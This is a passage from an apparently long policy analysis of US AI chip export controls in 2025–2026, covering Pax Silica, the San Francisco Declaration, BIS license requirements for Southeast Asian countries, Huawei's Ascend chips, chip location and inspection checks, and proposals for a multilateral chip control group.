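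Pax Pass, which starts in Panama, is the project most relevant to export controls. Officials would approve trusted shippers in advance, verify their cargo and speed it through the port. Bean thinks tracking shipments in real time could also help governments enforce controls on AI chips. The plan's next phase includes India and Indonesia, although Indonesia had not joined Pax Silica.

### India's place

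India would have been in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier, with the same national cap as Brazil. The Atlantic Council reports that India, the Emirates and Singapore objected to the idea that they had to stay at least a generation behind the most advanced technology.

India's place in that tier fit poorly with its other dealings with the United States. The two governments had worked together since 2023 under an initiative on critical and emerging technologies. In February 2025 President Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi replaced it with new programmes and promised a plan for building large-scale American AI infrastructure in India. The American chipmaker Micron had also agreed to build an assembly plant there.

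Nevertheless, India was not among the first members of Pax Silica. A trade dispute may explain the delay better than the reason the Elcano Royal Institute gives, that India's industry did not yet lead in any critical stage of chip production. India signed on 20 February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, ten weeks after the launch, and its factories had not changed in that time. Bean's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*, written soon after the launch, called India's absence worrying and urged Trump to sign the trade agreement then proposed with India.

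India's entry into Pax Silica was easy compared with its stalled attempt to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Pax Silica did not require India to sign a treaty, and China is not a member. India also gave up little, because the declaration has no binding terms. At the signing, Helberg said the partners were rejecting "weaponised dependency" (ANI, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*).

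At the same summit the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced a "National Champions Initiative" to bring partner countries' companies into American AI projects. When the Commerce Department published guidance on its AI export programme in March 2026, it did not mention the initiative. According to the Atlantic Council, foreign companies appeared ineligible to join the American consortia that the programme supports. An Indian company could therefore buy American AI systems through the programme but apparently could not help sell them.

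### The San Francisco Declaration

In November 2026 India also signed the San Francisco Declaration, which comes closer to export controls. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the ten signers as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the Emirates and the United Kingdom. The signers aim to stop unauthorized transfers and misuse of AI technology, and to identify which technologies and supply chains need more protection.

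Helberg had described a similar goal in January. He wanted members to agree on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, so that Washington would not discover that a foreign military owned a partner's biggest port. The signers set up five working groups for the purpose but imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Helberg told the Financial Times that one country may design a chip, another may build the equipment to manufacture it and a third may handle the shipping. Supplier groups have always had to deal with supply chains split across countries, but this one has started without the common list that the others began with.

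Open Magazine reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would probably sign the following week. On 25 November, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still counted only the original ten signatories.

### Does membership bring chips?

News of the San Francisco signing appeared on 16 November, the day BIS announced license requirements for Singapore and four other countries. Singapore had signed both declarations and belonged to Pax Silica from its first day. On 17 November two Singapore ministries said they were studying the details of the measure, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

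The other four countries, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, were not members. But the wider list does not support the idea that membership usually protects a country and that Singapore was an exception.

| Country | Pax Silica member? | License to import AI chips, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Since December 2025 | Yes, except for American companies |
| United Arab Emirates | Since January 2026 | Yes, except for approved buyers |
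| Qatar | Since January 2026 | Yes |
| India | Since February 2026 | No |
| Kazakhstan | Since June 2026 | Yes |
| Canada and Mexico | No | No |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Yes |
| Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil | No | Yes, except for American companies |

Canada and Mexico can import chips without a license, although neither has joined Pax Silica. Qatar has joined, but an American cloud company needs a license to bring chips there. It doesn't need one for Malaysia, which is not a member. BIS sorted these countries by older concerns about missiles and embargoes and newer ones about smuggling. The Emirates got their exemption through a separate deal, made seven months before Pax Silica existed.

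The founding declaration gave BIS little reason to treat members differently. Singapore could sign without accepting inspections, sharing licensing data or changing its customs law, so American officials could not tell from its signature whether companies such as Megaspeed could still move chips through the country. Members might have earned an exemption if the coalition had required such steps.

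Members did not get special treatment on access to AI models either. In June 2026, the month of the summit, the Commerce Department made Anthropic shut off access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national". When The National asked about the order, a State Department representative said that American dominance and the protection of critical technology were "not mutually exclusive".

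Membership could still help in ways that the license requirements don't show. BIS may approve members' applications faster or more often, but its November rule is too recent for anyone to have published the results. Singapore is also the regional base for many American technology companies, which are exempt from the new requirement.

### The arguments over Pax Silica

Supporters value the coalition more for the companies it brings together than for its text. Helberg estimated in January that members had about 76 percent of the world's capacity to make semiconductors. He expected them to discuss raising production, limiting dependence on any one supplier and giving one another preferential access to markets, starting with minerals. He denied that the plan was aimed at China, calling it "an America strategy".

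The Atlantic Council saw an advantage in Pax Silica over the Biden administration's policy, which ranked countries separately for each part of the supply chain. Under that policy, a government could be a preferred partner for minerals and second-best for chips. Pax Silica puts all the parts under one arrangement and admits members for what they can contribute, such as Japan's chip factories, Australia's minerals or the Emirates' capital. Members can also use an American "concierge" service for buying AI products.

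Bean considers the coalition the best available way to protect American technological leadership with partners' help, but it had produced few tangible results by mid-2026. The notable ones were a training programme with Stanford University and the Pax Pass pilot. Bean notes that critics had called the coalition non-binding, unfocused and centered on the United States.

Much of the doubt concerns the United States. The week of the launch, the administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. Bean argued that this decision did not fit the stakes described at the signing, and reported that officials and experts privately called the preparations extremely rushed. He thought partners understandably doubted that Washington would remain committed. Investments in mines and chip factories often take five to ten years, longer than the administration has left in office.

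The Elcano Royal Institute expects a two-level system in which "allies" build the supply chain together, while "clients" can buy chips on Washington's terms but wait longer in a crisis. Since November 2026 the label has been a poor guide to who can buy chips, as Singapore found, though a shortage would test the prediction better. The institute also warns that countries left outside may turn to Chinese hardware and adapt their systems to it, giving China lasting influence over them. They would then have better alternatives to American chips, and Washington would have less to offer them later.

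Opponents of Pax Silica in China and the Philippines object for different reasons. China's Science and Technology Daily called the San Francisco signers an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain in the name of security. In the Philippines, a member, tens of thousands of people protested against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields (Maxwell, 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*). So a government that joins for investment can face opposition at home to that investment.

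### What the outsiders want

The Emirates want to be more than a host for data centers. G42's chief, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible national export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), and nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers of the Abu Dhabi campus. American officials have an interest in that plan because customers who rent from Abu Dhabi would be using American chips under American rules. But if G42 has to become an American company, the Emirates' largest AI exporter will no longer legally be Emirati.

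Humain has similar plans for Saudi Arabia. It has developed an Arabic language model, Allam, and sells computing power as well as AI products for consumers and businesses. It says it needs more chips because companies and developers need wider access to advanced computing. Unlike G42, it has no published deadline for changing its nationality.

India's objection to being kept a generation behind suggests that it wants equal standing as much as supply. It offers engineers and a growing capacity to process minerals, and it already imports AI chips without a license. It mainly lacks the capital, power and data centers to use those chips on an American scale, and neither Pax Silica declaration obliges anyone to provide them.

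Malaysia and Thailand had hoped their chip assembly and testing factories would earn them a place in an American-led chip alliance. The November license requirement has raised doubts about Thailand's technology plans, according to Thailand Business News' *Washington's New AI Chip Mandate Tests Thailand's Tech Ambitions* (2026). The limit on renting is likely to hurt Chinese companies that use data centers in both countries, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The data centers' owners also stand to lose business.

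Brazil's strongest bargaining asset may be its minerals. The Elcano Royal Institute names it among the main sources of raw materials for chips, and the Atlantic Council points out that Pax Silica's members cannot meet their own needs for critical minerals. The council proposes a fund to help mineral-producing countries refine ore at home instead of exporting it. This would give Brazil a reason to join Pax Silica that does not depend on chip licenses, although its companies would still need those licenses after it joined.

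## Would the older routes work for AI chips?

A government that wants more American AI chips in December 2026 can bargain with Washington, sign declarations or help its companies apply for licenses. It cannot join a supplier group for chips, because none exists. Governments could create one or adapt an older arrangement, but they designed those for goods that are easier to track.

### Chips compared with older goods

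| | Power reactor | Ballistic missile | CoCom-era machine tool | AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual order | One or two | Dozens | A few | Thousands |
| Useful life | Decades | Decades | Decades | About five years |
| Can someone abroad use it over a network? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Main way to check on it after delivery | Inspectors measure the nuclear material | Satellites and radar pick up test flights | Officials visit the factory | Officials find the chip and identify its users |

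Chips are easy to smuggle because, as *Hard Then, Harder Now* points out, they usually fit in a shoebox. They are also easy to misuse without smuggling. A company in Beijing can train a model remotely on chips in Johor, Malaysia, but it can't run a Malaysian factory's machine tools that way.

The short life of AI chips helps the supplier. Once a utility has its reactor, the seller can withhold only fuel and parts. A data center has to replace its chips every five years or so to stay competitive, so Washington can punish a broken promise by blocking sales of the next generation. But each replacement also gives the buyer a chance to change suppliers.

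### What a cooperative government gains

An outsider has reason to accept controls only if suppliers then refuse it less often. Being an outsider has become a greater disadvantage in Southeast Asia. On 26 November, ten days after BIS announced its new license requirements, The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped deliveries to the region.

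The countries with easy access to chips are not always those that have done the most to control them. In October 2025 Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, wrote to the commerce secretary about smuggling through Malaysia. He credited Malaysian officials with cracking down on smuggling and strengthening their controls to keep their access to American chips (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). A year later BIS put Malaysia on its list anyway. India needs no license, although Lind and Mastanduno name it among the places where Chinese firms buy chips through dummy companies.

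China's own access to US chips makes cooperation look even less rewarding. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. By August it had reversed itself, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals, according to Lind and Mastanduno. Rogowsky (2026), in *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge*, adds that the US government was to receive 15 percent of the proceeds. The January 2026 rule on the more powerful H200 went further, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that the rule lets China buy high-end chips that it otherwise could not.

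A government could conclude from this that it would gain more by having something Washington needs than by running a good customs service. Brazil has minerals, and the Emirates had capital and a military partnership. Malaysia mainly offers enforcement, which has brought it no exemption so far.

### A rule to waive

When the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India, it waived specific paragraphs of its written rules, which were backed by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. AI chips have no equivalent treaty. Governments have not promised to forgo large AI clusters in exchange for anything, and no international agency has the right to inspect those clusters.

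This removes one danger of a waiver. No country gave up AI chips on the understanding that others would too, so none can say that the American deal with the Emirates broke a bargain. But without a common rule, each deal becomes the standard for the next. Saudi Arabia can ask why Humain still needs a license for each large purchase when G42 does not, and BIS can answer only with its own reasons for favouring the Emirates.

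The closest thing to a general rule is the limit on renting more than 12 million TPP to companies from China and other embargoed countries, since it applies in Japan as well as in Malaysia. If other governments wrote the same limit into their own laws, they would have a shared rule that they could enforce, tighten or waive. Many would find that hard because Wassenaar does not target particular states and several governments avoid naming China in their controls. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* found that no American ally had controls on advanced chips that applied to China as a whole, with the partial exception of Taiwan.

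### Checking where chips are and who uses them

Location is the easiest thing to check. A trusted computer in Singapore could send a chip a random number, which the chip would sign with a secret key built into its hardware, and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 1,500 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 750 km away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

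A smuggler can delay the chip's reply but cannot speed it up. The method would fail if someone extracted the chip's key and used it to reply from a computer nearby. An owner could also keep a chip offline, but officials would then have a reason to visit.

Inspection visits can be useful even if inspectors check only a small share of the chips. If a data center's owner secretly sold 500 of its 10,000 chips, inspectors who asked to see 59 chips, chosen at random by serial number, would have a 95 percent chance of asking for at least one that was missing. To have the same chance of detecting the sale of 100 chips, they would need to check about 300. By comparison, IAEA inspectors have to account for material that changes form inside a reactor.

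In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the Commerce Department to explore location checks on advanced chips. Senator Cotton's office proposed testing these checks in Malaysia, with faster customs clearance for chips that have them. Faster clearance would be a small reward, but a cooperative government could count on receiving it.

Neither method shows who is using the chips. A data center in Johor could have every chip in place and still be working for a company in Beijing. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore requires data centers and exporters to investigate their customers, including their indirect owners. That is much harder than counting chips. Lind and Mastanduno cite American officials who say that Chinese and Russian buyers can set up a shell company in days, while investigators may need years to uncover it.

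Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s through each of ten companies that appear to be Singaporean. An operator that believes the paperwork would count none of those 7,000 chips towards the limit on renting, although the total is about nine times the limit. Cotton suggested helping Malaysia build registers of companies' real owners and screen foreign investment in data centers. Those registers would do more to enforce the limit than any tracking device in the chips.

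Host governments might also object that Washington asks more of them than of American data centers. BIS's November rule does not appear to cover chips that have never left the United States. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring foreign customers' remote use of such chips under export controls. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects that cloud companies would have to check customers more strictly and keep records of individual transactions. Until a law like this takes effect, Malaysia can reasonably ask why a cloud company in Virginia has lighter duties than one in Johor.

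### One government or several

With one government in charge, no hostile member can veto an update. BIS can respond to a new smuggling route in months, while Wassenaar may take years. But other governments have little reason to plan around a rule that Washington may change after the next election or trade negotiation.

A group could make the rules more stable, but its members would first need comparable laws. CSIS found that most allies could add chips and chipmaking machines to their own control lists, as the Netherlands and Japan did in 2023, but had no equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule. The European Union had no list of restricted foreign companies and had to use sanctions instead. Japan's list covered only companies linked to weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. Allies also differed in their enforcement capacity and willingness to act.

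Negotiating with one government at a time also gives the targeted companies time to stock up. The United States announced its 2022 controls before its partners had agreed to match them, and Chinese companies used the gap to stockpile chips, chemicals and the older kind of lithography machine, which prints circuits onto chips.

### Huawei as the alternative supplier

Malaysia has given the clearest sign that buyers may turn elsewhere. Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked company, manages a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project meant to keep sensitive government data inside the country, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that officials were leaning towards Huawei's chips (carried by Deccan Chronicle as *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, 2026). If it does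 choose them, Malaysia would be the first foreign government known to have chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. Wang (2026) noted in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that the government had not announced a supplier and that the number of chips was unclear.

Washington had warned against buying this chip, as Stan (2026) points out in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*. Rogowsky writes that in May 2025 BIS declared that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in violation of American controls and that using them would also be a violation. A person quoted in the Bloomberg report said the Malaysian government sees the choice as purely commercial. Malaysia was considering Huawei two months before BIS imposed its license requirement, so the requirement cannot explain Malaysia's interest, although it may strengthen it.

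Huawei's chips are still well behind Nvidia's. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the Ascend 910C could perform 780 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500. That is roughly 80 percent of the H100's and 35 percent of the newer B200's. Buyers also have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips.

Quantity has been the tighter limit. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to companies in China. That is less than half of the Emirates' yearly quota of Nvidia chips. Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and gets fewer usable chips from its older ones. But *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a fuller Ukrainian version of the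 Bloomberg story, reports that Huawei's prospects improved in 2026. By then Huawei was seeking customers from Southeast Asia to the Middle East and competing to build an AI data center for the Egyptian government. The Trump administration responded by working on a rival bid.

The Egyptian case shows that Huawei can weaken American controls before it delivers many chips. Gheorghe described the same effect in the nuclear market, where buyers used one capable outsider to get better terms from everyone else. But Huawei could not yet supply the Gulf's largest projects, so its offers help most with modest government systems such as Malaysia's.

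### The joining condition for Malaysia and Brazil

A country gains from joining only if (d_out − d_in) × V exceeds S + K. The calculation below takes V, the value of the controlled goods, from the Malaysian project and treats its $494 million as one year's demand. That figure probably covers more than chips and may take several years to spend, but it also leaves out every other Malaysian buyer.

The remaining figures are assumptions. Suppliers refuse 40 percent of orders (d_out) if Malaysia stays out and 10 percent (d_in) if it joins, and inspections and customer checks (K) cost $20 million a year. A Huawei chip is worth 35 or 80 percent as much as the American chip it replaces, based on the TPP comparison. The last column shows the most forbidden business (S) Malaysia could lose and still gain from joining.

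| Case (money in $ million a year) | V | Gain from joining | Largest S at which joining pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative supplier | 494 | 148 | 128 |
| Huawei chip worth 35 percent as much | 321 | 96 | 76 |
| Huawei chip worth 80 percent as much | 99 | 30 | 10 |
| No alternative, but 30 percent of orders refused after joining | 494 | 49 | 29 |

For a host, S is mainly the income from renting chips to Chinese companies. If the country keeps $3,000 a year per chip after paying for the hardware, it would earn $128 million a year from about 43,000 chips, which would need a site of roughly 60 megawatts. It would earn $10 million from only 3,300 chips. Chinese companies have rented from giant data centers in Malaysia, so by this measure S could easily have exceeded the gain from joining.

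BIS's November rule changes the calculation because it is meant to end large rentals to Chinese companies whether or not Malaysia cooperates. S is now only the business that Malaysia could keep by tolerating evasion, and BIS has threatened to punish countries that tolerate it. On paper, joining now looks better for Malaysia. The weak point is d_in, because the rule's summary lists penalties for tolerating evasion but no reward for preventing it. If Malaysia enforces the limit and suppliers still refuse 40 percent of its orders, it gains only protection from those penalties.

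Brazil's position is simpler because S is close to zero if it hosts little Chinese computing. With the same refusal rates and the same $20 million for enforcement, Brazil gains from joining once its companies want more than about $67 million of chips a year, or some 2,200 chips at $30,000 each. One medium-sized data center would create enough demand. Brazil would probably accept a modest offer, but the US government has not published one.

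### Proposals for a chip control group

Lind and Mastanduno doubt that any group could sustain joint controls on China for long. They argue that governments start with a short list of goods and then lengthen it, partly because civilian technology also helps the target's armed forces. Officials also turn to export controls in a crisis, and politicians accuse one another of being soft. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that, in the Economist's words, "could be bought by anybody at a thousand different places".

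Partners lose more trade with every addition, and today's partners have more to lose than CoCom's members did. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10 percent of CoCom countries' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate by withholding minerals. South Korea and Taiwan are afraid of antagonizing China, and the Netherlands and Germany face no direct threat from it.

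If partners don't join its controls, the United States is tempted to apply US law to their companies. When it did so in the early 1980s over a Soviet pipeline, European governments told their firms to ignore the embargo. Foreign manufacturers can also avoid these restrictions by removing American parts from their products. Lind and Mastanduno link such restrictions on satellites to a fall in American companies' share of the world satellite market, from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005.

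Events since their 2025 article support only part of this argument. BIS extended its controls to five more countries and to rented computing, as they would have expected. But it also relaxed its rules for China, and most of America's partners did not defect. The European Union added controls on chipmaking equipment in 2025 and 2026. Interest in Huawei has come from Malaysia and Egypt, which were never partners in the controls.

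Kevin Wolf, a trade lawyer, and Emily Weinstein, a Georgetown University researcher, want a fifth supplier group. (This Wolf is not the State Department official who testified about China in 2004.) In *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed* (2023), they argued that the four existing groups cannot reform while Russia has a veto, and that the groups' mandates exclude most controls aimed at one country. A few governments could start the new group, because a small core of allies makes nearly all the important technology. Those governments would first agree on the legal powers and staff that each national agency needs.

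Critics told them that officials were already overstretched and that nobody had a clear idea of what the group would control. They replied that governments should hire more experts and announce a shared vision, because the alternatives would be worse in the end. They wrote that American controls on other countries' companies eventually prove ineffective and cause friction with allies.

Lind and Mastanduno agree with Wolf and Weinstein about the limits of American pressure, but they disagree about how a formal group would affect hesitant governments. Wolf and Weinstein fear that informal cooperation will fade unless governments write it into law. Lind and Mastanduno think a formal group would force countries to choose publicly between the United States and China. South Korea might then decline to join, and Washington would be back to threatening South Korean companies. Vaughan and Feng (2022),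 in *Washington’s Multilateral Export Control Impasse*, also expected a new group to have trouble being both broad enough to close loopholes in third countries and strict enough to slow China.

Experience so far supports something between the two. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, calls the American agreement with Japan and the Netherlands a political success, but only "a single tactical victory". Japan and the Netherlands never matched every American control, such as the ban on citizens working in advanced Chinese chip plants. Kilcrease attributes the agreement to patient diplomacy, technical consultation and goodwill from cooperation on Russia. The United States has less of that goodwill in Malaysia or Brazil.

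Rogowsky proposes a "Tech Control Alliance" based on the Group of Seven rich democracies. Its members would share control lists and license data and persuade other countries to join. Sharing license data would help even without a common list, because a company refused in one country could not quietly place the same order in another. But all these proposals start with producer countries and leave the countries that host data centers to be persuaded later.

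*Chips for Peace*, a 2024 article by the American lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, proposes a deal that would offer hosts more. The United States and its allies would regulate their own advanced AI for safety, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use their control of chips to stop others from undercutting the arrangement. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology in return for promises to use it peacefully.

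Hosts would find this bargain easier to defend at home than a promise to help contain China, because the suppliers would accept limits too. But India used plutonium from a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes in its 1974 test, so a promise of peaceful use can't be relied on without inspection. The plan would also work only if Washington wanted binding safety rules. In June 2026 the United States was instead gathering signatures in support of pro-growth policies over strict regulation.

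### Separate deals and the charge of inequality

Supporters of separate deals can cite the Emirates' promise of matching investment and the deadline set for G42, terms that no group of forty governments would have negotiated. Verdier's arithmetic also supports separate deals when countries want very different things.

The weakness is that nobody outside the US and Emirati governments can tell what another country would have to do to get the same terms. Those terms also depended on wealth and military ties that few countries have. A country with strong customs controls and little money may reasonably conclude that Washington is selling access.

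Countries in the lower tiers have the broader complaint that ranking them makes existing inequality permanent. Partners of the United States protested against the Diffusion Rule before the Trump administration dropped it, according to Morrison Foerster. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has said his country does not want to be merely a consumer of technology developed abroad. The effects of a chip limit can compound, because companies with less computing power win fewer customers and train fewer engineers, which leaves them with less money for the next generation of chips.

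Most countries joined the NPT even though it is also unequal, but they received a promise of peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. The American chip rules commit the United States to nothing similar. A better defense of the chip rules is that most countries, including India, can import chips without a license, and that the November list is about smuggling. That argument would be more convincing if BIS published what a country must do to leave the list, and the exclusion for American companies also weakens it.

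### The five routes applied to chips

**Informal cooperation** would require a host government to enforce the American limit on renting without announcing it, while BIS quietly approved more licenses. Sweden and Switzerland did much the same in the 1950s. Malaysia might like the discretion, because it trades heavily with China and does not want to join a coalition against it. But Chinese companies would notice when their rental contracts ended, and BIS publishes its country lists, so people would see an unexplained exemption for Malaysia within days. The arrangement would probably fail because Malaysia could not count on the reward. It lost its license-free access after tightening its controls, whereas Switzerland got most of the licensing benefits of cooperation without signing anything.

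**Adherence** would need a standard text for governments to accept. BIS could publish an undertaking that covered permits for re-exports, location checks, registers of company owners and random inspections. Any country that accepted it would leave the list of risky destinations after, say, a year of clean results. Few countries might accept, as the MTCR has only four formal adherents and some governments regard the status as second class. More countries would be interested if the undertaking gave them access to chips, but a later administration could withdraw that access. Congress could reduce that risk by writing the benefit into law, as it did with the exemption from missile sanctions.

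**Conditional admission** is the hardest route to copy. Brazil passed an export control law and ended three missile projects to gain membership in the MTCR. A chip group could set similar conditions for hosts, but the producers would have to share decisions that Washington now makes alone. A host with a veto could also block updates, as Russia has in Wassenaar, for as long as it remained a member. Producers might let hosts vote only on matters such as inspections and keep decisions about the control list to themselves. India, which has resisted second-rank status in the nuclear group, would be unlikely to accept that.

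**A waiver** is the easiest to grant, and Washington has in effect given one to the Emirates. Unlike India's nuclear waiver, G42's approval has an expiry date, so the United States keeps some leverage after the first chips arrive. But six smaller governments were able to insist on consultations and reporting for India's waiver in 2008, and no foreign government has that power over a BIS exemption. The likely problem is that other countries will ask for the same terms, and Washington will have no criteria for refusing any of them.

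**Recognition of equivalent controls** fits existing American practice best. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes the exemptions in the December 2024 equipment rules as rewards for countries, such as Japan and the Netherlands, whose controls match American policy. BIS could similarly exempt finished chips from license requirements when they go to countries that control re-exports and large rentals. This would not require consensus, and a country could qualify without joining a coalition or naming China.

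The hard part would be deciding what counts as equivalent. Singapore had good laws on paper, but American officials still suspect that one of its companies passed on billions of dollars' worth of chips. So BIS would have to judge results, such as the share of sampled chips that inspectors find in place and how often a host's own officials uncover a disguised Chinese customer. A country that reported many violations might be enforcing well, so BIS would need to avoid penalizing honest reports. It would also need enough inspectors of its own to check the countries that reported none.
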